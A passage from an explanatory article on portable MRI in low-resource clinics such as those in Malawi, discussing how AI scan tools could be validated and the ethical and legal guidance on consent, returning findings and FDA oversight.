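Hospitals with both kinds of scanner could first test such a tool by scanning the same patients on both. These patients should include people with the infections, malarial brain disease and injuries that the small clinics treat, because few developers have trained or tested models on these conditions, according to Chetcuti and Chilungulo.

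### Ethical and legal guidance

The most detailed guidance on portable MRI comes from a US working group and covers research, not routine care. *Ethical, legal, and policy challenges in field-based neuroimaging research* (Shen, Wolf and colleagues, 2024) gives the group's recommendations for studies far from a hospital. The group's companion article, *Conducting Research with Highly Portable MRI in Community Settings* (2024), turns them into a checklist.

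While planning a study, researchers should arrange for qualified people to interpret the scans. They should also plan how a participant with an unexpected finding will get timely medical care, even if the nearest hospital is hundreds of miles away. When asking for consent, they should explain how they use AI and that it may be biased if its training data didn't represent the people being scanned.

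The checklist also makes researchers responsible for ensuring that "any AI-generated or modified images are accurate and reliable". Checking this for an enhancement model would require paired high-field scans from a similar population, which many of these places can't provide.

Ethicists disagree about what to tell participants who have little access to care. Some argue for returning fewer findings, or none, because the participants can't act on them. Others argue that disadvantaged communities have at least as strong a claim to their results as anyone else. *Far from Home* recommends against withholding findings from underserved participants who have agreed to receive them, and asks researchers to provide a route to care. If a model reads the scans, someone would also have to confirm a finding before the family is told. Without that check, 20 of the 34 families with an alarm in the screening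 example would hear that a healthy infant might have a brain abnormality.

Participants may also mistake a research scan for medical care. The working group asks researchers to correct this misunderstanding during consent. That is harder when the same scanner serves both research and care, as in Blantyre, where a research group acquired the Swoop and doctors then began using it for their patients.

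The law offers only partial protection. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* finds that some portable MRI studies could fall outside the main US rules on research ethics and medical privacy. FDA rules for medical device studies cover some of these projects, but the agency would struggle to police many small operators. The article suggests that voluntary codes of conduct may work as well as binding rules. US research rules generally wouldn't govern a clinic in Malawi that used triage software for ordinary care. The FDA cleared the Swoop on the assumption that a trained physician would interpret the images, so a clinic that relied on software alone would be using the scanner in a way the agency hasn't reviewed.
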